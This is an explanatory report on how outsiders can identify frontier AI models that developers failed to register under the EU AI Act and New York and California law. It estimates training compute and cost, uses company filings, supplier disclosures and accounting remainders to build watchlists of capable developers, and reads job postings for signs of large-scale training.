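# Finding frontier AI models that were never registered, from public evidence

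## What an unregistered frontier model is and what has to be shown

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, the kind that now runs chatbots, coding agents and research tools. Since 2025 a few jurisdictions have required the companies that train them to notify a regulator, file a statement about themselves, or publish documents about the model. All of these duties depend on the developer coming forward. A model is unregistered if its developer owed a notification, filing or disclosure and did not make it. A model that no duty applies to is "not covered", however powerful it is, and an outsider may be unable to tell it from an unregistered one.

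People without access to a company's files can still look for unregistered models through open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from publicly or commercially available information. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) They first need to know what would count as finding one, and that depends on the law as much as on the technology.

### The case for registries

The proposal to register models is older than the laws. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose and could not find out who was building something more powerful. They saw no reason to treat large AI models differently from corporations, securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, all of which register with the state. They wanted the threshold set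 slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers of models above it would tell the government, in confidence, the models' size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), co-written with Hadfield, later proposed a more detailed design. Developers would register before deployment and check their entries twice a year. Each entry would cover the model's size, training compute, data, hardware and test results. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover, and companies using a frontier model would have to verify that it was registered.

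Hadfield and colleagues expected most compliance to come from people who mean no harm. They saw this as a benefit because a registration rule would help reveal those who evade it. But an evader stands out only to someone who already knows the model exists. The ban on using unregistered models would have helped with this by giving every customer a reason to check registration, though it would not have exposed a model with no customers. Neither the EU's notification rule nor New York's statute contains such a ban, so checking falls to regulators and anyone else who takes an interest.

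### Training compute and how to estimate it

A law that singles out the most capable models needs a dividing line, usually an amount of training compute. This is the total arithmetic done to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

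There are two standard ways to estimate it. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it processes). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, analysts set P to the number of active parameters.

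The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that peak they reached. The Commission applies this to a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

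By the same arithmetic, a dense model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. That takes some 5.6 million H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. Reaching New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes 100,000 chips. Projects of that size need money, buildings and staff, so outsiders have some chance of finding them.

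The legal total can exclude some of the computation the chips performed. Under the guidelines, a developer must count all the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples it throws away. It may leave out model evaluations, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to train the model in question, a process called distillation. An outsider who multiplies chips by time will therefore tend to overestimate the legal total, and a distilled model may come close to its parent in ability while staying under the threshold. The developer's own figure need only be accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could really be just over 10^25. An outside estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 is not enough to show that a breach has occurred.

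### What triggers each duty

The relevant category in the EU's AI Act is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this category once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52* of the same text, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

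Those last words mean that the duty to notify can arise before training starts. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total beforehand and to notify then if it exceeds the threshold. The deadline can pass months before the public hears of the model. A provider may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must still notify.

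The duty applies only to providers that place a model on the Union market, whether paid or free, and wherever the company is based. Offering access to a model through an API (the interface other software uses to send it requests) or a chatbot on a website counts as placing it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* reproduces beside the text, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is therefore debatable how far the duty covers models that stay inside a company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

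The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure as under review. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. Anyone who accuses a developer of failing to register a model that passed the threshold has to use the figure in force on the day the duty arose.

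The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer can be in breach of it before then. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but not its models.

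The statute covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. On that wording, a large developer that trains a model in a New York office and never makes it available to anyone still has to file. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, is less exact, describing the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York.

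California's SB 53 relies on publication. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's law has the same compute and revenue thresholds and adopts SB 53's language on safety frameworks and transparency reports. A federal executive order from June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government early access to their top models. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare describes that framework as voluntary on its face, so a developer that doesn't take part has not missed a required registration.

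| Law | Who must act | Compute line | Duty | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers placing a model on the EU market | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks | A list of models, which the Act foresees |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | 10^26 | File a disclosure statement about the company | A list of the companies that have filed |
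| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | All frontier developers | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report on deploying a new model | The report |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million | 10^26 | Publish transparency reports and, for large developers, a safety framework | The documents |
| US federal framework | Nobody; participation is voluntary | None | None | Nothing |

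New York's revenue test could miss a secretive developer. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in Manhattan and sells nothing. Investment is not revenue in ordinary accounting, so the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, and it owes no disclosure statement. It owes a transparency report only if it deploys the model, which in the New York State Senate's text means making it available to a third party. If it keeps the model to itself, it must still report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even if an investigator proved that the model exists and used three times the threshold amount of compute, it would not count as an unregistered model under New York law.

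Affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, and an affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A subsidiary of a big technology company is therefore a large developer from its first day, while an independent start-up with the same chips is not. But the test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales first pass $500 million during 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028. The EU rule has no revenue test, so the same company would have to notify the European Commission as soon as it planned to offer the model in the EU.

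### The four things a finding must establish

A claim that somebody has failed to register a frontier model contains four separate propositions:

1. The model exists.
2. A named developer made it.
3. Its training compute is over the threshold in a particular law.
4. That law applied to this developer and this model at the time, and the developer did not do what it required.

Evidence for one of these often does little to establish the others. An impressive anonymous model on a public website almost proves that the model exists, but doesn't show who developed it. A contract for 100,000 chips suggests that a company has the means to cross the threshold, but the company may be renting the chips out or training many small models on them.

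A breach is hard to claim because doing so involves both a legal question and a factual one. An outsider can often work through the legal question, using facts such as whether and since when the model has been on the Union market, what the company's revenue was, and whether it has staff or servers in New York. The factual question is whether a notification arrived. According to the European Commission, providers notify the EU by writing to a dedicated mailbox at the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules. Nobody else can look inside that mailbox, and much other communication is private too. The AI Office has received information from providers and held compliance talks with them since 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In most EU cases, then, the most an outsider can honestly say is that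 a model looks notifiable and that the Commission should check whether it has the notification.

A public list would help, and Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. There is no sign that this list has appeared. Neither the Commission's page for Article 52 nor its page on the obligations of providers links to one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, which announced the start of enforcement in August 2026, mentions a newly published list, but that list names the signatories of a code on labelling AI-generated content. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that in September the Commission would not tell the German news site heise which model versions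 are available in the EU. The list of models with systemic risk could still be elsewhere on the Commission's websites.

Even if a list were published, a model's absence from it would not prove that the developer failed to notify. Suppose confidentiality keeps a fraction c of notified models off the list. A model whose developer never notified is certain to be missing (unless the Commission added it on its own initiative), while a notified one is missing with probability c, so absence multiplies the odds of non-notification by 1/c. With no list at all, c is 1 and absence carries no information. If the list left out 30% of notified models, and 5% of developers in a comparable position failed to notify (both figures are invented), absence would raise the probability of a failure from 5% to about 15%. That might justify a letter to the developer, but hardly an accusation. A model may also be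 absent for innocent reasons. The provider may have notified and persuaded the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, or the notification may be too recent to appear on the list.

New York's list should be more informative, since the statute requires everything on it except the contact details to be published. But it will name companies rather than models, so it won't show whether a company has one frontier model or ten. A company missing from the list may be in breach, or it may be exempt because its revenues were too low, at $400 million for example.

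The absence of a document is better evidence when the developer has a duty to publish it. If a known developer has deployed a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and its website has no transparency report, anyone can see the omission. But the developer may dispute the compute figure, and this test doesn't work for a model whose developer is unknown.

### Four situations that look alike

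Reports of a "secret" or "unknown" model can refer to quite different things, and the hard part of the case changes with each.

In a stealth release, a developer offers a model to the public under a codename and does not say who made it. Anyone can query the model, so its existence is clear, and what has to be shown is who developed it. The codename is not evidence that the developer failed to notify the regulator, because the EU notification is due so early that a compliant developer will have sent it long before the release. The AI Act fits these releases a little awkwardly, since it defines a provider as one who markets a model under its own name or trademark, which a codename arguably is not. But the European Commission treats a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository as the provider, and that seems the closer analogy. New York's definition of "deploying" excludes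 access given to third parties mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could claim this exclusion for an anonymous trial on a comparison website and so delay its transparency report. A large developer would still have to file the disclosure statement, which is required for developing the model.

Other models are sold under a different name, for example when a company puts its own brand on a model that it licensed, or on one that it downloaded and adjusted. The most likely mistake here is a false alarm, because the original developer may have notified the model long ago. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third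 of 10^25 FLOP. Light fine-tuning and rebranding fall far below these thresholds. But if the original developer has clearly excluded use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, that company counts as the provider and may not realise that it owes a notification.

An internal-only model is one that only its developer's staff can use. Investigators have no interface to test, so they have to infer whether the model exists, even when the company is famous and its computing power is well documented. Their legal position is also weaker, because there are doubts about how far the EU duty applies to such models.

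In a covert project, the developer hides the effort itself, perhaps behind a shell company or inside an organisation that nobody associates with AI. An investigator has to start from the chips, electricity, money and specialised people that training at this scale requires, because, unlike in the other situations, there is no known model or developer to investigate.

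## Listing who could have trained one, from filings and computing contracts

The search starts with money, because a developer can hide a model more easily than the bill for training it. Investigators first draw up a watchlist of organisations they judge able to have trained a model over the legal threshold. Being listed means that an organisation's hiring, papers and public interfaces deserve a closer look, not that it is accused of anything. Leaving out a real developer is a worse mistake than adding a harmless name, because nobody will examine the missing developer at the later steps, while an extra name adds a few hours of work.

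### What a run at the threshold costs

An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 chips, and renting them at $2 per chip-hour costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 chips for the same 90 days and costs about $14 million.

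Developers have since moved to faster chips. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the same 16-bit number format, and at twice that in a less precise 8-bit format that some developers use for training. It also costs more to rent; the $4 an hour in the table below is a round assumption. The last row is for the H800, the variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% of peak speed and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and the row uses the middle of each range.

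| Chip and format | Share of peak | Price per hour | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Chips for 90 days | Cost of 10^26 | Cost of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | $2 | 69 million | 32,000 | $140 million | $14 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | $4 | 31 million | 14,000 | $120 million | $12 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 40% | $4 | 15 million | 7,100 | $62 million | $6 million |
| H800, 16-bit | 23% | $2.12 | 123 million | 57,000 | $260 million | $26 million |

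Across those ranges, 10^26 FLOP on H800s costs from $120 million to $560 million. All these figures cover only chip rental for the final run, and exclude staff, data, experiments and failed attempts.

These sums are small for the biggest developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also runs AI data centres. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at one site in Memphis. Three days of that rent would pay for a 10^26 run on B200s.

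### How many names the list needs

The number of firms above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. If budgets for AI computing follow the same pattern, a threshold that is ten times cheaper to reach puts about ten times as many organisations on the list. For example, if 40 organisations could pay for a 10^26 run (an invented figure), around 400 could pay for one of 10^25. The list also grows when the legal threshold stays the same, because moving from H100s to B200s in 8-bit format more than halves the price of a run.

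At 10^26, the list is short enough that an analyst can hope to know every organisation on it and read its filings. At 10^25, banks, drug companies, well-funded universities and start-ups that have closed a single large funding round can afford a training run, so money alone excludes very few of them. The analyst needs a second condition, such as signs that the organisation employs people who have run large training jobs.

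The list also has to include organisations other than the famous laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, concluded in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to organisations other than the frontier developers. Much of it presumably serves ordinary products, but any large owner of chips could in principle train a big model or rent the chips to someone who does.

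A useful entry records the organisation's legal name and who controls it, the most it could have spent on compute in any twelve months, the chips it owns or has contracted for, the largest model it is known to have trained, and the date of the newest evidence. Who controls it matters because New York counts affiliates' revenue, and the date matters because most of this evidence is months old by the time it becomes public.

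### What companies have to tell investors

Nearly all public evidence about compute spending comes from investor-protection rules, which require companies to disclose what shareholders need to know. That rarely includes the number of operations used to train a particular model.

| Source | What it has to contain | When it appears | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share prospectus (Form S-1) | Audited accounts, risks, large commitments | Shortly before the share sale, after months of confidential review | Compute per model, some suppliers' names |
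| Hong Kong prospectus | Accounts and main costs | Three to six months after the period covered, in the two cases below | Compute per model |
| US annual and quarterly reports | Accounts, and whether any customer brings in 10% or more of revenue | 60 to 90 days after the year, 40 to 45 after a quarter | That customer's name |
| US event report (Form 8-K) | Major contracts outside the ordinary course of business | Four business days | Contracts the company considers ordinary or immaterial |
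| US private-placement notice (Form D) | Company, officers, amount sought and amount sold | 15 days after the first sale | Investors' names, most uses of the money |
| Chip or cloud announcement | Nothing, if no filing rule applies | Often long before delivery | Delivery dates, who will use the chips and for what |

A prospectus is the most informative of these documents, but it can stay confidential for months. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed almost five months later, on 26 October. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that, under SEC procedures, a company doesn't have to publish its drafts until 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors.

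Anthropic wrote in its public filing that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the passage and lists the company's main suppliers. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most readers took the $8.945 billion figure from the filing, but like the passage, it combines training and deployment, so nobody can work out from it how much went into training.

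The October version also lacked full third-quarter results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the omission innocent because 26 days is too short to prepare such figures to prospectus standard. Anthropic added them in an amendment on 2 November. Citing that amendment, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, reported a compute and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion for the quarter, including $5.0 billion under short-term commitments to a provider that Anthropic did not name. A 10^26 run at $140 million would be 1.4% of that quarter's expense. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, so anyone using such a filing should check every version.

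A company's expenses are a better guide to its computing power than its spending commitments. From Anthropic's filings, Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion in commitments for future compute and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion. The lower total may leave out deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and data-centre leases worth $125.2 billion, which would explain most of the gap. By November, commitments of every kind came to about $895.4 billion, of which Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion was conditional or could still be cancelled. Anthropic expected to pay only $69.8 billion of the total, or about 8%, in the year to September 2027. An analyst who divided $895 billion by the price of a chip-hour would therefore count some computing power that does not exist yet.

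The two Hong Kong prospectuses are less well known but more useful, because they disclose spending on compute for research and development. They come from MiniMax and Zhipu (which trades as Z.ai), Chinese developers that listed in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million from October 2024 to September 2025, and Zhipu spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. These figures exclude the cost of serving customers, so Denain and Wu could compare them with the estimated cost of the models each company had released. Zhipu's figure covers only fees to outside computing services. The company also owns and leases some equipment but did not separately report its use for research, so its true spending was higher by an unknown amount.

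Both companies belong on a watchlist of developers that could have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP. MiniMax is a marginal case at 10^26 FLOP, because one training run of that size on rented H100s would have used up its whole research compute budget for the year.

### What suppliers disclose about their customers

A developer that publishes no accounts may still appear in another company's filings. While Anthropic's draft filing was confidential, its contract with SpaceX became public because SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written during those months to reconstruct the confidential document, took the contract's price of $1.25 billion a month from that disclosure. Your AI Reference also reported that the contract ran to May 2029 and that either side could end it with 90 days' notice. All of this was published by 4 June, more than four months before Anthropic's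 public filing.

Companies do not always name their business partners in SEC filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the SEC in 2026, and counted 18 relationships. Both sides named each other in four, only Anthropic named the other party in eight, only the other party named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two.

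The same count gives a rough estimate of recall, the share of real cases that a method finds. If Anthropic had stayed private, someone reading only the other companies' filings would have found eight of the 18 relationships, or 44%. That is an upper limit, because the 18 exclude any relationship that left no public trace. But finding one relationship is enough to put a company on a watchlist.

Suppliers' filings would be much less likely to name smaller customers. Cape Fear Advisors found that suppliers tend to name Anthropic when its contract is large relative to their own revenue. Akamai, a network company, has a contract worth 39% of its revenue a year, and reported that it was "no longer immaterial in amount or significance to the Company". Alphabet, Google's parent, sells Anthropic about ten times as much per year, but that is only 4.1% of Alphabet's revenue, and its filings mention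 just "a private company". Amazon is the exception, since it names Anthropic even though the sales are only 1.5% of its revenue.

A customer that paid $140 million to rent enough chips for a single 10^26 run would account for about 3% of Akamai's revenue, which by the same figures is about $4.3 billion a year. That is below the share at which Alphabet discloses nothing, and at Alphabet the same customer would account for only 0.03%. The accounting rule on customers above 10% of revenue would apply only if the supplier's revenue were $1.4 billion or less, and even then the supplier could withhold the customer's name. Supplier filings can therefore reveal companies that spend billions on compute, but probably not a developer that bought just enough to cross the threshold.

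What a company discloses also depends on the type of document. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus but wrote "Customer B" in its quarterly report. Broadcom, which designs chips, named Anthropic in an event report in April and then wrote "our customer". Akamai's filings include a commitment of about $11.6 billion that does not appear in Anthropic's prospectus. The section of a prospectus on major shareholders can also mislead, because it covers holders of voting shares and so leaves out Amazon and Google, which hold non-voting shares.

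An analyst can sometimes identify an unnamed buyer or provider by matching amounts in two companies' accounts. SpaceX's Customer B accounted for $5.028 billion of its revenue in the third quarter, and Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute from an unnamed provider in the same quarter. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two figures and cited a Bloomberg report that Customer B is Anthropic, but drew no further conclusion. That caution seems right, though few other companies could have spent that much. The method needs accounts from both sides and an unusually large amount, so it would rarely identify a small, secretive buyer.

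Announcements of chip purchases, by contrast, produce too many names. The company that owns the chips may not be the one that trains on them. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, for example, built data centres and then rented part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. An announced deal can also fall through. For instance, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure its own lease. The analyst should therefore list a chip owner's known tenants in its entry and count the chips only once.

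There is very little public evidence about companies that neither sell shares to the public nor rent from a supplier that discloses its computing contracts. A US private-placement notice shows how much money a company raised, but not how much of it will be spent on computing. Some companies don't have to file even that notice, because they rely on the statute's own exemption for private offerings rather than on the SEC's more detailed rules. Outsiders often learn about private developers' finances from leaks. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* recounts how OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. The accounts listed costs of $34 billion, close to half of them paid to Microsoft. Leaks of this quality depend on someone with access choosing to talk, and are more likely at a famous company with many investors.

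### Subtracting the models that are known

Where total spending is known, there is a tempting accounting check. Estimate what each released model cost to train, subtract those costs from the total, and see whether enough money remains to have paid for another model:

Remainder = R&D compute spending − estimated cost of the final training runs of released models

If the accounts give only one total for all computing, as Anthropic's do, the analyst must first guess the cost of serving customers and subtract it.

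OpenAI in 2024 is a good test of this subtraction, because Epoch AI has estimated both what the company spent on research and development compute and what its final training runs cost. Press reports based on documents shown to investors put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute bought in 2024, for a research and development total of $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about a tenth of that total.

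Denain and Wu later repeated the exercise for the two Chinese companies. The last two columns below show the remainder converted into training runs at the H100 prices calculated above.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Remainder | As 10^25 runs | As 10^26 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion | 320 | 32 |
| Zhipu, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million | 14 | 1.4 |
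| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million | 8 | 0.8 |

On paper, OpenAI had enough money to train 32 secret models above New York's threshold, though no one thinks it did. Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic data and on testing ideas before the final run. Some goes to models they never release, but the accounts do not separate that spending from the rest. All three companies have a remainder large enough for several hidden models at the EU's threshold, so one should expect a large remainder whether or not a company is hiding anything.

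The remainder is also very imprecise. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost $130 million with all three at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end. Those extremes are unlikely, but the difference between them would pay for seven more runs of 10^26. Spreading the research charge over three years instead of two would add $1 billion to the total. The leaked figures also included a projection for the last quarter of 2024.

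The same difficulty arises with smaller companies, though the sums are smaller. Denain and Wu estimate that one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million, and the difference would pay for three training runs of 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, uses chips less efficiently, and their assumptions for it are inconsistent. The main text assumes 5% to 20% of peak speed, while the appendix assumes 1% to 10%.

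Another innocent explanation for the remainder is that companies pay for a model months before releasing it, so the remainder includes spending on finished models awaiting release. Denain and Wu allow for this by comparing each period's spending with models released one quarter later, but a model released after a longer delay would still look like a hidden one.

OpenAI's recent history suggests that watching for changes in the remainder would not help an analyst much. Its spending on research and development compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while Epoch AI concluded that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. The remainder grew quickly because OpenAI put more of its effort into experiments and new methods, but a hidden model would have produced the same pattern.

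The check also weakens as companies spend more on compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A $140 million training run would have been about a third of its 2023 compute spending. At the latest rate, the same run would be about 0.35% of a year's spending, far less than the error in any outside estimate.

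The subtraction is more useful for clearing a company than for accusing one. MiniMax rents all its research compute, so its figure should be nearly complete. Its remainder of $109 million is well below the $260 million that a 10^26 run on H800s would cost at middle values, and just below the $120 million it would cost at the lowest. A hidden model of that size is therefore unlikely for that period, though 8-bit training, which MiniMax has used, could lower the cost enough to change that conclusion. Zhipu's remainder is also below the middle value, but the accounts leave out its own hardware, so this clears it with less confidence. The subtraction can't rule out a 10^25 run at either company.

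### A funded company with no product

Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion more in 2025, but at the end of 2025 it had no model that outsiders could examine. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Because it has released no models, there are no known training costs to subtract from its total spending, and it has not published accounts that would show that total.

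The company's $3 billion in funding could have bought at most about 2 × 10^27 FLOP on H100s rented at $2 an hour, twenty times New York's threshold. The company could have had more computing power than this, because investors that own data centres can contribute computing power as well as cash.

For a more likely figure, we can assume the company spent half its money on compute over two years, or $750 million a year. We can also assume it put between about 10% and 23% of that into final training runs, as OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax did. That gives $72 million to $170 million a year for final runs, enough for 0.5 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. On this estimate, the company could easily have passed the EU's threshold and might have passed New York's, so it belongs on both watchlists.

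A company that plans no product has less reason than most to finish a large model. It could spend years on many small experiments, each far below any threshold, or keep most of the money in the bank. Its funding would look the same whether it did either of these or trained a large model.

Supplier filings would probably not show whether the company could have trained a frontier model. Google Cloud announced in 2025 that it would supply the company with Google's own AI chips, which is good evidence of access to serious hardware. Without that announcement, outsiders would have had little evidence. A customer paying $500 million a year would account for about 0.1% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet withheld Anthropic's name even when Anthropic accounted for 4.1%.

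Proof that a company had trained a large model would not prove a breach, because New York's law has a revenue test and the EU's duty may not cover models used only internally. The entry for Safe Superintelligence at the end of 2025 should therefore read "able to train above 10^25, possibly above 10^26; no evidence that it has; probably not covered if the model stays internal". Reports that it had received tens of thousands of chips would strengthen the case that it could train above 10^26, and a public release would change the assessment of whether the model is covered.

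## Reading job postings, staff moves and research papers

So many organisations can afford a training run at the EU's threshold that a watchlist based on money alone would be too long. Far fewer employ people who could carry out a run of that size. Many of those people leave traces in job advertisements, online career profiles and papers. An analyst can use these traces to shorten the list and, occasionally, to find a model that its developer has not released.

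### Jobs that imply large-scale training

Most employers who advertise for AI staff want people who can apply a model that another company trained. Some specialities, though, are of little use to an employer that doesn't train large models itself. The clearest example is pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens. Another is distributed training, which divides that work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Hardware fails often at that scale, and one fault can halt the whole run, so the developer also needs engineers who can find faults quickly and restart the run from a saved copy. Job postings often call this work cluster reliability.

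| Advertised work | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training research, preparing trillions of tokens of text | The employer builds models from scratch | The models are small or specialised |
| Distributed training, cluster reliability | Runs on thousands of chips | A cloud provider supports its customers' runs |
| Practice environments for reinforcement learning | Later-stage training of a capable model | The starting model is someone else's, or the employer sells environments |
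| Data-centre design and leasing | Access to a lot of computing power | The chips will serve users, or tenants |
| Fine-tuning, prompt design, helping customers adopt AI | Use of existing models | Large developers hire for these jobs too |

No row is enough evidence by itself. A bank might hire one pre-training researcher to build a small model of its own transactions. If it also wanted reliability engineers for a cluster of 5,000 chips, the small model would no longer explain its hiring.

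Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examines the roles open in early March 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, all of which are already closely watched. OpenAI had 21 openings for designing its own chips and Anthropic had none, but Anthropic was hiring people to oversee data centres that outside firms would build. It also had several openings for building training environments, including on a team for long, realistic tasks. From 15 other vacancies, Denain and Hutcheson inferred that OpenAI was working on a portable device with a camera. They found postings most informative about new ventures, because a vacancy on an existing product could have many explanations.

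Job openings are a poor guide to what a company's current staff do. The 21 chip roles were 3% of OpenAI's openings, which implies about 700 in all. Research made up 7%, or roughly 50, while sales and related work made up 28%, or roughly 200. Someone who saw only these openings might mistake OpenAI for a software vendor with a small research lab. A listing also doesn't show how many people the company will hire. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none.

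### Where the data come from and what they miss

To search beyond a few famous companies, analysts buy data from firms such as Lightcast, which collects online job advertisements and career profiles. The data includes the full text of each advertisement and each person's past employers, education and skills. Analysts usually identify AI jobs by keyword. *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (Our World in Data, 2026), for example, uses a Lightcast series that counts any posting with at least one AI-related skill, including work on AI ethics and governance. This measure is far too broad for finding people who train frontier models.

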